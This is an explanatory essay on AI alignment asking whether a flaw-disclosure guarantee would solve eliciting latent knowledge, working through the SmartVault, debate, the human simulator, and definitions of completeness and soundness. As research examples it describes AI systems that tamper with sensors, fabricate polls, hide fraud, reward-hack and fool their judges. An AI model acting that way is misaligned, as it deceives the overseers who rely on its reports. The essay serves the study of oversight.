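# Whether a guarantee that AI reports every flaw it knows of would solve eliciting latent knowledge

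## The two problems: disclosing flaws and eliciting latent knowledge

Developers train modern AI systems partly by having someone rate their outputs, such as answers, programs or plans, and making highly rated outputs more likely. An *oversight protocol* is a procedure in which humans, often with help from AI, judge an AI's outputs and train it on the results. The *judge* is the human, with or without AI help, whose verdict decides the reward.

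This works as long as the judge can tell good outputs from bad ones, but it can fail when the AI knows something about its output that the judge does not. An early post, *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, compares this to hiring a physicist and paying them based on how good their answers look to a layperson. Such a contract encourages lazy and incorrect answers, even though the physicist could give better ones.

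A judge's verdicts can already diverge from the truth during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which a language model solved mathematics problems and a second language model, standing in for the human judge, supplied the only reward. The judge's ratings kept rising, but the share of correct answers soon peaked and then fell. The results don't show whether the model knew that its later answers were wrong, since training can lead a model to persuasive errors even when it has no better answer. If the model does know, it already contains the facts that would correct the verdict, and the problem is how to elicit them.

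Two lines of research address that difficulty. One aims to make AI systems disclose the flaws in their own or each other's work. The other, *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), aims to train an AI to report what it knows, including what its trainers cannot check. They sound like the same project, and the researcher Paul Christiano has worked on both.

### Disclosing flaws

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, wrote that a key step for alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) is to ensure that models "honestly tell us everything they know". They admitted that the phrase is vague and specified that if a model recommends a plan because it believes the plan has certain consequences, it should also tell people those consequences.

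Barnes and Christiano want to prevent the harm done by a misaligned AI, which foresees the damage a plan would do, knows that people would object, and recommends the plan anyway. An incompetent AI, by contrast, does damage because it fails to foresee it. A supervisor who knew everything the misaligned model knew would foresee the damage too, and could train the model not to make such plans. Barnes and Christiano also state this goal as a requirement for the training mechanism, which should favour the correct answer to a problem whenever a model can find it efficiently. The mechanism should need only a manageable number of human judgements and a reasonable amount of computation to do so.

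Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar idea, *informed oversight*, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's main statement of its safety strategy. They argue that misalignment would be impossible if the overseers knew everything the AI "knew" when it produced an output and always correctly endorsed the outputs. They use "knew" broadly to cover all the information in the system, including biases from training that the AI could not put into words, much like a person's unconscious biases. Informed oversight does not protect against harm whose cause lies wholly outside the system. For example, if an AI designs a new compound and nobody, including the AI, foresees that it is destructive, Shah and colleagues class the result as a mistake.

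They then adopt a weaker goal for their research programme, which they call amplified oversight. For a single input and the AI's output on it, they want human feedback as good as the human could give with a full understanding of the AI's reasons for that output and unlimited ability to reflect on the right decision. This standard covers only the feedback. Whether an AI trained on such feedback also behaves well on inputs unlike those in its training is a separate problem, which the paper assigns to other methods. The strategy is still current, and Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, call the 2025 paper the best place to read their team's overall vision.

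Asking an AI to report flaws is useful because checking a reported flaw is easier than finding it. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that one does what the client wanted. But if a second AI points to a few lines that defeat the client's purpose, a human can quickly judge whether the complaint is right.

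The aim is for the trained AI to satisfy a *flaw-disclosure guarantee*, meaning that it tells the judge every flaw it knows of in an output and asserts no flaw that it knows to be absent. A *known flaw* is a fact the AI knows that would lower the judge's verdict on the output if the judge believed it. Neither Barnes and Christiano nor Shah and colleagues state the guarantee in exactly these words or claim that any method achieves it.

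The most developed proposal for exposing flaws is *debate*. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each statement exposes a flaw in the one before it, and the exchange stops when a debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The judge only has to follow the one line of argument that two strong opponents chose to argue about, rather than survey every consideration about Alaska and Bali. Debate depends on a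 claim, which the paper calls empirical, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose error neither debater can feasibly locate, have shown that this claim fails in some cases. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) still explains debate as a way of zooming in on flaws until a human can judge what is left.

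Debate is a protocol, while the guarantee is a property that an AI might have after training. In the experiments of Brown-Cohen and Kenton, one model proposes a solution and a second model, the critic, attacks it. The developers keep only the first model's opening answer for use. The protocol counts as working if the opening answers are correct, even if the critic lies, so it can produce good solutions without producing a critic that satisfies the guarantee.

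### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the other problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They introduce it with the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that protect a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI operates them.

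This AI's central component is a *predictor*, which takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Many action sequences are too complicated for humans to follow, but humans can still watch the predicted footage and say whether they like the outcome. Another model learns to imitate those ratings. The system then searches for an action sequence whose predicted footage should earn a high rating, and executes it.

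People rate the footage rather than the room itself, so they would rate a sequence of actions that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake, or tampers with the camera, as highly as one that keeps the diamond safe. More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues decline to rely on them, partly because a capable enough planner might defeat them all, and partly because they think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

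If the predictor correctly forecasts that a tampered camera will still show a diamond, it must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation. In that sense, it "knows" about the tampering. So they add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the part of the computation in which the predictor works out what is happening, and that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful "no" would be enough for a human to reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. In terms of flaw disclosure, the missing diamond is a known flaw of the plan.

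The 2021 report does not say to whom the knowledge is latent. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the problem and takes "latent" to mean latent for the person asking the question. That person may even have the same data as the AI. In one example, a drone streams its laser scanner readings to both its own AI and a human operator. The operator sees every point the scanner records but cannot interpret the points, while the AI can infer from them the size and shape of the objects around the drone.

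### What would count as a solution

Christiano and colleagues measure any solution against an *unaligned benchmark*: a model, a loss function that scores how badly the model does its task, and an optimisation algorithm that finds parameters with a low loss. For the SmartVault, the benchmark is the predictor without a reporter. Someone who claims to have solved ELK must supply a modified model, with the same inputs and outputs, that can also answer a question Q in natural language after producing everything else. They must also supply a training procedure for it that uses a similar amount of computation. The solution succeeds if the trained model meets three conditions:

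1. It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about the same as the benchmark's.
3. When someone asks Q, it gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than another answer A′.

The conditions on time, loss and training computation make a solution *competitive*, meaning that training an AI with it takes only a little more computation than training the same AI without it. They are there because somebody may build the dangerous version if the honest one is much slower or weaker.

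Condition 3 makes the problem an ELK problem. It is worded negatively, ruling out answers the AI gives while clearly knowing better. The AI may still be ignorant, and it may give a poor answer if it has no better one. Friedl and colleagues word their definition positively, asking for a training strategy that yields a capable agent which honestly reports its beliefs. The 2021 version asks for somewhat less, since an answer that leaves people arguing about what the AI "really knew" does not count as a failure. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define knowledge. They argue that they don't need to for now, because every approach they had examined failed in cases where nobody would dispute that the AI knew.

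The simplest way to train a reporter is to ask it about situations in which humans are sure of the answer, reward correct answers, and hope that it stays honest in situations humans cannot follow. To see how this might fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. It can be used to compute how probable each variable's values are given the evidence. The same training could then produce two very different reporters.

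A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into the human's variables. Suppose the human's net has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor's net has a variable for what occupies each point in space. The translator finds the point that holds the diamond and reports the matching value of the human's variable.

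A *human simulator* uses only the footage and the actions to predict what a human would conclude from them, and gives that conclusion as its answer. When the footage would fool a human, the simulator gives the fooled human's answer, regardless of what the predictor has represented about the room.

Both reporters give the same answers wherever humans judge correctly, so training only on such cases gives no reason to prefer the honest one. The two terms are still standard. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a method for getting models to generalise to stricter oversight than they were trained under, uses them to explain ELK.

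An *ontology mismatch* occurs when an AI models the world in concepts that do not match human ones. An AI might model the world as atoms where people think of solid objects, but it is at least easy to imagine translating between the two. Christiano and colleagues worry far more about messy mismatches, in which the AI's internal structures correspond to nothing a person would recognise as a concept. When ARC announced the report, it described the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and the human's.

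*Narrow elicitation* restricts ELK to questions that humans already understand and that anyone who knew what was happening could answer unambiguously. It covers the case of a thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, but excludes ambiguous cases, such as someone replacing the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years. Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that the narrow version is enough for safety. They reason that people whom AI keeps alive and well can leave the harder questions to their wiser future selves.

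### The builder and the breaker

ARC tests proposals with a game on paper. A *builder* proposes a training strategy. A *breaker* describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally and how the humans answer questions. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that it might produce instead. The builder can then dispute the scenario, ask for more detail and look for contradictions. If the builder refutes the scenario, the breaker has to find another. Otherwise, the builder needs a new strategy.

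The SmartVault discussion is a round of this game. The builder proposes to train on easy questions, and the breaker supposes that the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets. The builder hopes that training will produce the direct translator, and the breaker responds that it could produce the human simulator instead. To win, the breaker must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. The human simulator meets these conditions because it will say that the diamond is in the room even when the predictor has forecast the footage by representing a fake in the diamond's place.

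The builder claims a worst-case solution, one that works whatever the model learns and however far developers scale it up. A single plausible counterexample refutes that claim, even if the scenario is unlikely. Christiano and colleagues use this point to answer the objection that real neural networks are not Bayes nets. They agree that real networks are messier, but argue that a predictor could work at least partly like a Bayes net, and that a strategy that fails in such a simple case shouldn't yet be trusted in harder ones.

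They give two main reasons for setting such a high standard. First, a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, perhaps with little warning or time to find a replacement. Second, working on paper is faster, since a researcher can reject many strategies in the time it takes to implement and test one.

When the breaker wins, the strategy is not guaranteed to work, but it may still work on the systems that people actually build. Christiano and colleagues consider even the simplest strategy plausible in practice. When the builder wins, nobody has yet thought of a counterexample to the proposal, but this doesn't prove that it works. The three authors disagreed about the prospects. In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at all.

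### Would the guarantee solve ELK?

Barnes and Christiano's stated aim, read literally, covers the SmartVault. The AI recommends actions that result in the diamond being gone, and an AI that told people everything it knew would mention this. Yet a year later, Christiano and colleagues concluded that ELK would remain unsolved even if debate and related methods trained AI assistants to do science and describe the results honestly, as well as the available time and resources allow. Shah and colleagues likewise warn, in their discussion of oversight, that better training signals may not be enough, and that training may also need some form of regularisation, a built-in preference for one kind of model over others that fit the same data.

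There are two ways to reconcile the hope with the verdict. The guarantee may be weaker than the slogan suggests once "every flaw it knows of" is defined. Or it may be strong enough, but debate and related methods may be unable to provide it. These possibilities call for different arguments, so they are separate questions.

One half of the question is whether the guarantee implies a solution to eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI tells its judge every flaw it knows of and invents none. Does it follow that the AI never gives an answer it unambiguously knows to be worse than another, and that it costs little more to train and run than the same AI without the guarantee?

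The other half is whether anyone could show that a particular protocol produces an AI with this property. For debate, Li and colleagues prove that honest play is the best strategy for both debaters when a claim breaks down into parts so that a few errors among them cannot overturn the whole. Their theorem concerns which side wins the game. It does not address whether training will find the honest strategy, or whether a debater who plays it has also disclosed everything it knows.

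## What it means to report every flaw the AI knows of

Suppose a SmartVault plan lets a thief take the diamond and puts a replica on the pedestal. An AI that reports every flaw it knows of should mention the swap. But how much the guarantee promises depends on questions people could answer differently: whether the AI knows of the swap, whether the swap is a flaw, whether a vague warning counts as a report, and how many such plans the AI can leave unreported and still count as reporting "every" flaw.

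### What the AI knows

The simplest way to test what an AI knows is to ask it, but the result depends on how one asks. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Paul Christiano imagines a system that answers the same questions differently in Spanish and English, so an observer could ascribe two different sets of beliefs to it. Asking can also create the knowledge being tested for. *Implicit Knowledge in Unawareness Structures* (2023), a work on the logic of awareness, discusses implicit knowledge, meaning what a system would know if it were aware of more. One could test for this by drawing the system's attention to a proposition and then asking about it, but that would make the knowledge explicit. Likewise, an AI might only work out that the diamond will be a replica because somebody asked.

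A guarantee that covered only the flaws the AI would mention when asked would also be too easy to satisfy. A human simulator denies a well-hidden swap however one phrases the question, so the guarantee would not require it to disclose the swap.

Observers can also infer beliefs from behaviour. In Christiano's example, if a chess program is assumed to be trying to win, its move shows what it must believe about the position. Similarly, if an AI's plan includes making a replica to the diamond's exact measurements, that suggests the AI expects the original to go missing. The inference depends on assuming the right goal. If the chess program is trying to look like a human player, the same move shows what it expects a human to do. A commenter on Christiano's post objected that nobody can recover an imperfectly rational agent's beliefs from its outputs without first assuming how it is irrational.

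On the widest reading, an AI knows whatever its internal computation tracks. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113327, and would have output 0 had that number been composite, then in some sense it knows that 113327 is prime. Christiano is unsure whether anyone can make this precise, because 113327 could not have been composite. With neural networks, researchers can train a *probe*, a small model that reads a fact off the network's internal activations. Shah and colleagues count a factor behind a harmful output as known if a probe could predict it, even if the AI cannot put it into words. But a powerful enough probe might work out the answer by itself, so Christiano adds that a reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to a system must not do the hard work itself.

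Existing models seem to know things that they do not reliably state. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* bases this conclusion partly on Burns and colleagues (2022), who found directions in language models' activations that carry information about whether a statement is true, without using labels for what the models believed.

Christiano and colleagues give seven informal signs of knowledge for judging the breaker's counterexamples. They do not treat any of them as strictly necessary, but think that a case which clearly shows all seven is compelling evidence that the AI knew better. Suppose that someone asks about the swap, "Is the original diamond on the pedestal?", and the AI answers "yes". The signs then apply as follows:

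1. *The question is plainly about something in the world, both here and in all the relevant training examples.* It asks where one particular stone is.
2. *The AI's answer is very different from the better one.* "Yes" and "no" are far apart. An error of a thousandth of a carat in the diamond's weight would not count.
3. *The thing in question has observable effects that humans roughly understand.* People know that a stone nobody touches stays where it is, and that a simple theft leaves an empty pedestal.
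4. *The AI understands how humans use the relevant words.* It can predict what people would say about diamonds, replicas and thefts, including hypothetical ones. It also answers correctly when a swap is clumsy enough for humans to notice.
5. *The fact matters to the AI's own task.* The predictor has to forecast footage, and the footage depends on whether the diamond has left and what now stands in its place.
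6. *Some feature of the AI's computation reliably goes with the fact, and the AI performs better because of it.* Perhaps one internal variable is high whenever the original has left the pedestal, and the predictor uses it to forecast later frames.
7. *In this particular case, the same feature makes the AI's output score much better than that output would have scored if the AI's answer had been true.* Imagine that the vault sets down the replica while the original is still there. The camera would show two stones, and a forecast of one stone would score badly. The forecast succeeds because the predictor registered that the original had gone.

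The seventh sign is hard to establish when the fake is very good. If the predictor has only learned to track whether some diamond-like object is on the pedestal, its forecast would be equally good with the original or the fake in place, and its "yes" would be an honest mistake. The swap is a known flaw only if telling the two stones apart improved the predictor's forecasts.

Christiano and colleagues admit that people might still doubt that the AI knew, even in a case with all seven signs. The builder could then argue that the AI did not know, and people would have to judge whether the builder was right.

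### An overseer who knows at least as much

In an earlier post, Christiano says an overseer has *ascription universality* if it knows at least as much as the AI on every reasonable account of the AI's knowledge. He uses this definition to try to avoid the question of what the AI really knows.

The overseer, A, is a system that answers questions, such as a human judge helped by debaters, and we find its beliefs by asking it. The AI, C, is a computation. Its beliefs are whatever any reasonable procedure would ascribe to it based on its answers, behaviour or internal workings.

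It would be too much to ask that A be more accurate than C about everything, since even learning a true fact pushes some estimates in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore compares the two from the viewpoint of a third party, such as the engineers deciding whether to trust A. Write 𝔼 for the third party's expectations, 𝔼ᴬ for the overseer's and 𝔼ᶜ for those ascribed to the computation. The overseer *epistemically dominates* the computation if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs,

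𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴬ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᴬ, 𝔼ᶜ)]

Dominance means that the third party trusts the overseer's estimate even after learning what the computation believes. Let X be 1 if the diamond will be gone and 0 if it will not. The engineers, who are the third party here, hear that the overseer puts the probability of loss at 5% and the AI puts it at 99%. If they still settle on about 5%, they think the overseer has already taken account of anything useful the AI believes. If they move towards 99%, they think the AI knows something the overseer doesn't, and dominance fails.

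No single overseer can dominate every computation, because some computations are arbitrarily sophisticated. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with the computation, and hopes it needs to be only slightly more powerful. A family of overseers is ascription universal if every computation is dominated by the overseer matched to it. The discussion under the post gives the example of an AI that designs a computer with a hidden backdoor. If the backdoor would work, a universal overseer will know about it. Such an overseer would know of every flaw the AI knows of, on any reasonable reading of "knows".

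The definition has gaps. Christiano does not formally define "reasonable", and dominance depends on who the third party is. If the engineers know even a trivial fact that the overseer does not, they cannot fully trust the overseer. An AI can also get lucky by acting on an assumption that turns out to be true, even though the overseer was right to consider it silly.

*Nuances with ascription universality* interprets the property as a formal version of honesty and adds a harder case. If an AI that deceives its programmers is replaced with a lookup table of everything it would have output, the table deceives them in the same way but has no hidden reasoning to which anyone could ascribe beliefs. A commenter on the post agrees that the table is easy to dominate, but argues that the overseer should have to dominate the process that produced it.

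Shah and colleagues also include the training process in what an AI "knows". In one of their scenarios, developers reward a trading AI for making money and penalise it when they catch it trading on inside information. Training might then select an AI that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraud. This AI could report everything it believes without mentioning the fraud. For a guarantee to cover this case, the AI would have to be candid and someone would also have to examine how training shaped it.

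### What counts as a flaw

A flaw could mean a breach of stated rules. Breaches are comparatively easy to check for, but the people who write the rules cannot foresee everything. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI that helps to plan a new city and wants every neighbourhood to have the same layout. It fabricates polls that favour the plan and hides negative feedback. A rule against false evidence would cover the polls, but not the fact that most people would dislike the city, which the AI also knows.

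On one possible reading, a flaw is any fact that would lower the judge's verdict if the judge believed it. Nobody then needs to list the possible problems in advance, but what counts as a flaw depends on the judge, who may overreact to a harmless fact or dismiss a serious one. For example, "The diamond will leave the pedestal tonight" sounds alarming until someone adds that a jeweller will clean it and bring it back. An AI that discloses the first fact should therefore be free to add the second.

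A flaw can also lie in a combination of facts. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater in human debates could make claims that were each correct but misleading together. If three facts would change the verdict together but none would alone, the combination has to count as a flaw.

A third reading uses the verdict the judge would reach after long reflection instead of the present one. It fits the standard that Shah and colleagues set for oversight, and it can catch more flaws. For example, a client might see nothing wrong with a contract clause today but object after working out how it interacts with another clause. Used alone, though, this reading gives the AI an excuse not to report things people dislike now. The city-planning AI believes that people would accept its layout "if they knew better", so it could decide that their dislike was no flaw. A strong guarantee should cover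 facts that would lower the verdict either now or after reflection.

### What counts as a report

At minimum, an AI could raise an alarm, telling the judge that something is wrong with the plan but not what. This is enough if the judge can reject the plan. It is less useful when every available plan has some defect, because the judge cannot compare how serious the defects are.

Naming the flaw is more informative than reporting only that one exists. If the AI reports that "the stone on the pedestal will be a replica," the judge knows what is at stake and has something to check, even without understanding how the vault made the replica. The AI can't always name the flaw, because it may know that an argument contains an error without knowing where, or may know facts that match no human concept.

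A more demanding standard would require the judge to understand the flaw and why it matters. Even an honest AI might not always meet this standard. Barnes and Christiano think human experts can justifiably be 90% confident of far more answers than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time, with every step open to checking. An expert may rely on sophisticated concepts, or on instincts built up from many examples, and neither is easy to turn into an argument. If an AI recognises a bad plan in the same way, it could name the problem truthfully and still fail to make the judge understand it.

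### Which flaws "every" covers

Under an average-case guarantee, the AI might report the flaws it knows of in 99.9% of flawed plans. That could be acceptable for an assistant that answers one question at a time, but a planner searches many plans for the one with the best verdict. Suppose the search covers a million plans that look excellent but have a flaw the AI knows of. The AI reports the flaw in 999,000 of them, and the search can then choose among the remaining thousand.

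Christiano raises the same problem for his own definition. Someone who selects from many computations may find one that tricks the overseer, even if the overseer would not expect any particular one to succeed. He suggests treating the selection as part of the computation that the overseer has to match.

A worst-case guarantee avoids the problem by covering each output separately. In Friedl and colleagues' worst-case definition of honesty, an honest answer is the one the agent considers most probable, and an agent is honest only if it answers honestly under every possible distribution of inputs, including those absent from training.

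Even a worst-case guarantee doesn't cover flaws the AI never thought of. One example is the compound that nobody foresaw would be destructive. Shah and colleagues give another example, in which an AI jokes about death when nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral. A duty to report known flaws cannot prevent such mistakes, though more capable AI or better information may.

An AI may also have all the information it needs to find a flaw but never draw the conclusion. Friedl and colleagues set this case aside by assuming that agents make the best possible use of their models of the world. Real systems have limited computation, so a guarantee about known flaws has to exclude conclusions they have not reached. That creates a loophole, since an AI that avoids looking for flaws has fewer to report. Overlooking some flaws would make the AI worse at its task. For example, a predictor that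 loses track of the diamond will forecast the footage less accurately. But if a side effect never affects the footage, the predictor can ignore it and forecast just as well.

### Completeness and soundness

The guarantee requires both *completeness*, meaning that the AI reports every flaw it knows of, and *soundness*, meaning that it invents none. Without soundness, an AI could satisfy the guarantee by reporting every possible flaw in every plan. It would report a theft whether or not the diamond was safe, so the judge would learn nothing.

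For an output x, define four sets of statements:

- K(x): the statements about x that the AI knows to be true.
- N(x): the statements about x that the AI knows to be false.
- D(x): the statements that would lower the judge's verdict on x if the judge believed them.
- R(x): the statements that the AI reports as flaws of x.

The known flaws of x are the statements in both K(x) and D(x). The two conditions are then:

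Completeness: K(x) ∩ D(x) ⊆ R(x)

Soundness: R(x) ∩ N(x) = ∅

An AI that reports all of D(x) for every plan x is complete, but it breaks soundness whenever D(x) contains a claim it knows to be false. An AI that never reports anything is sound, but it breaks completeness whenever it knows of a flaw.

Christiano and colleagues encounter a need for something like soundness when they discuss correcting errors in human training labels. They suggest training an AI critic to point out how the human might be wrong. They accept that the critic will often leave the human unsure, as long as the human remains confident in enough cases. In a footnote, they concede that a sophisticated enough AI might be able to make a human uncertain about anything.

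Soundness rules out invented objections, but many statements belong to neither K(x) nor N(x) because the AI is unsure of them. The AI could therefore hide the theft in a list of a thousand remote possibilities and still meet both conditions. Counting the AI's own probabilities among the things it knows makes such hiding harder. If the AI gives one item a probability of 99% and each of the others one in a million, those probabilities also affect the verdict, so completeness requires the AI to report them.

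Probabilities also make the guarantee stricter than honesty as Friedl and colleagues define it. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance the diamond will be safe and a 40% chance it will be gone. If asked where the diamond will be, it can honestly answer "in the vault", since that is the most probable location. But a 40% risk of loss would lower almost any judge's verdict, so a complete report must include it.

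The readings combine into three versions of the guarantee, each adding to the one before. All three require soundness. "The flaw-disclosure guarantee" without a qualifier means the middle version.

| | Weak | Middle | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knows** | The AI would say it if asked | Also facts that the AI tracks and uses to do its task better, as judged by the seven signs | Also any belief that a reasonable procedure would ascribe to the AI or its training process |
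| **Flaw** | Breaks a stated rule | Also anything that would lower the judge's verdict if believed | Also anything that would lower the verdict after long reflection |
| **Report** | Raises an alarm | Names the flaw | Makes the judge understand the flaw |
| **Every** | On average, over typical outputs | For each output | For each output |

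## Whether the guarantee and a solution to ELK imply each other

An AI with the flaw-disclosure guarantee would also answer questions as honestly as ELK requires, provided the guarantee covers answers as well as plans. The reverse does not hold, because an AI could answer every narrow question honestly and still leave serious flaws unmentioned. This report derives both claims itself from the definitions given so far, without considering whether any training method could deliver the guarantee or a solution to ELK.

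### From the guarantee to honest answers

The guarantee covers an AI's outputs, including its answers to questions, so a judge can ask for the flaws of the answer "yes" just as for the flaws of a plan. The judge then only needs a rule for scoring answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest one when they discuss how to cope with errors in human training labels. They generate an alternative A′ to an answer A, and give A a penalty of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than A′ and 0 otherwise.

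Suppose the judge marks answers in this way, and the AI offers A in reply to a question.

1. Imagine that the AI unambiguously knows that another answer, A′, is better than A.
2. A judge who believed this would mark A down, so it is a known flaw of A.
3. By completeness, the AI reports that A′ is better.
4. The judge discards any answer against which the AI reports a better one. An answer that survives is one that the AI does not unambiguously know to be worse than another, which is what ELK's third condition demands.

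Soundness ensures that at least one answer survives. If the AI ranks an answer at least as high as all the others, it knows that no other answer is better, so a sound AI cannot claim that one is.

The judge does not have to believe the AI's reports. Someone who has watched flawless footage of a diamond may refuse to believe that the stone is a replica, but the rule in step 4 still discards the answer "yes".

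The derivation also covers honesty as Friedl and colleagues define it. They call an answer dishonest if the agent considers some other value more probable, and the AI would have to report that as a flaw.

A judge could use the guarantee to answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?" about a plan that swaps the diamond for a replica. The judge first submits "yes", and the AI reports that "no" is better because the diamond is gone. The judge then submits "no", and the AI doesn't object, because it knows of no better answer and may not invent one. If the AI had no idea where the diamond was, it would object to neither answer, and the judge would learn that it didn't know. If it objected to both, either the guarantee has failed or the question rests on a false assumption, such as that the vault ever held a diamond.

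The rule is harder to apply when the AI is unsure. If the AI thinks "yes" is only 60% likely to be right, it must report the 40% chance that "yes" is wrong, even though "no" is a worse answer. The judge should therefore discard an answer only when the AI reports that a specific alternative is better, and treat any other doubt as a caveat.

The judge must also settle what "better" means. Friedl and colleagues list four ways for an uncertain agent to read a question about a quantity: as being about whether it believes a particular value is correct, how probable it considers each value, what value it expects on average, or what its best guess is. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 60% chance that no thieves are in the building and a 40% chance that five are. Its best guess is none, its average is two, and it may not believe that any particular number is correct. Friedl and colleagues choose the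 best guess, but if the judge wanted the average, "none" would be a flawed answer.

Answers can also be probabilities, which are hard for a human to judge with the marking rule. Christiano and colleagues ask whether a forecast of 10% is unambiguously worse than one of 90% if the diamond stays in the room. One outcome can't settle this, because unlikely things happen. An AI with the guarantee can do better than the human, because it knows which forecast misstates the AI's own probability.

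### Counting the queries

The number of answers the judge must submit depends on how much each report contains. Suppose the question is "Where is the diamond?" and it could be in any of 1,048,576 places in a city. Under the weak version of the guarantee, the AI only raises an alarm. The judge may have to submit up to 1,048,575 places, one at a time, before a single candidate remains.

Under the middle version, the AI names the flaw. If it knows where the diamond is and the judge submits the wrong place, it must name the right one. The judge then submits that place to check that the AI doesn't name a better one, and has the answer after two submissions.

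A judge who gets only alarms can save effort by asking whether the diamond is in the northern half of the city, then repeatedly halving the remaining area. Twenty questions are enough, with at most two submissions for each. This works if the AI gives one place a probability above 50%, but it can fail if the AI is less sure. For example, if four places have probabilities of 40%, 0%, 30% and 30%, the last two together have a 60% chance, so the AI honestly directs the judge to that half. The judge ends up with a place that has a 30% chance, although the AI's best guess has a 40% chance.

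Halving also helps little when the answer is text. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, and there is no obvious way to divide them into meaningful halves, so the judge needs an AI that names the better answer.

### When the AI says it knows of no flaws

An AI might respond to a plan by saying "I know of no flaws". That statement is also an output, so the guarantee applies to it. If the AI knows that the plan leaves a replica on the pedestal, a judge who learned of the replica would reject both the plan and the statement. The AI must therefore report the replica as a flaw in both.

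A guarantee that covers only answers is therefore more powerful than it looks. For any plan, the judge can submit "you know of no flaws in this plan" as an answer, and the AI must then disclose the flaws it knows of. Asking for the flaws in "I know of no flaws in my statement that I know of no flaws" adds nothing, because the fact that would refute it is still the replica.

An AI's statement that it knows of no flaws cannot show whether the AI has the guarantee, because an AI without the guarantee can make the same statement falsely and then falsely vouch for it.

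### What the derivation needs

The derivation works only if the guarantee counts the AI as knowing everything that ELK counts it as knowing. The middle version does so because it uses ELK's seven signs of knowledge. The weak version counts only what the AI would say if asked, so a human simulator could satisfy it while insisting that the replica is the diamond. The weak version would still be useful because the AI would volunteer whatever it would have said if asked, which would help a client who doesn't know which clause of a contract to ask about.

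The guarantee must also cover answers. If it covers only plans, it still reveals that the diamond is missing, because the loss would turn the judge against the plan. But it doesn't reveal the colour of the thief's car if no verdict on the plan depends on that colour. A judge who can submit their own plans can get round this with a plan such as "bet £1,000 that the thief's car is red", which has a known flaw whenever the AI knows that the car is blue. This doesn't work if the guarantee covers only plans that the AI proposes.

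Losing facts like the car's colour may be tolerable. Christiano and colleagues hold that to defeat an ELK method, one must show that the model hid something that matters. But a fact that doesn't affect the current plan may matter later, as the car's colour would if the police began looking for the car.

If the guarantee holds only on average, so does the honesty that follows from it, and a planner's search will tend to find the exceptions. As a partial remedy in practice, Christiano and colleagues suggest training several different reporters and treating an action as problematic if any of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that fails in unfamiliar situations is probably echoing what a human would say, so one alarming report deserves attention even if the other reporters disagree. This reasoning fails if training has rewarded any of the reporters for saying alarming things.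 The remedy therefore compensates for some incompleteness only if the reporters are sound.

Finally, a solution to ELK must be competitive, while the guarantee doesn't limit cost. Ideally, Christiano and colleagues want the extra cost to grow more slowly than the benchmark's cost. They think it very plausible, for example, that a model able to explain why a protein folds as it does would cost significantly more to train than a more powerful version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. If disclosing flaws were that expensive, the guarantee would still lead to honest answers, and people could use such an AI to check a few very important decisions, but the guarantee would not count as a solution to ELK.

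### From honest answers to the guarantee

Suppose instead that somebody has solved narrow ELK, so the AI answers concrete, unambiguous questions honestly. A judge can then get the AI to disclose flaws by asking it the same list of questions about every plan, such as whether the diamond is in the room, whether the camera shows what is in front of it, and whether anyone will get hurt.

If the AI knows that a plan removes the diamond, it has to say so when the judge asks about the diamond. It also cannot invent a theft, because it would know that its answer was worse than the truth. Honest answers therefore provide both completeness and soundness for flaws that the list covers. The earlier derivation shows that the guarantee, applied to answers to the same questions, makes those answers honest. The guarantee and a solution to ELK are therefore equivalent on a fixed list of narrow questions,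 given the same standards of knowledge, scope and resource use. They are not equivalent for flaws that no question on the list would bring out.

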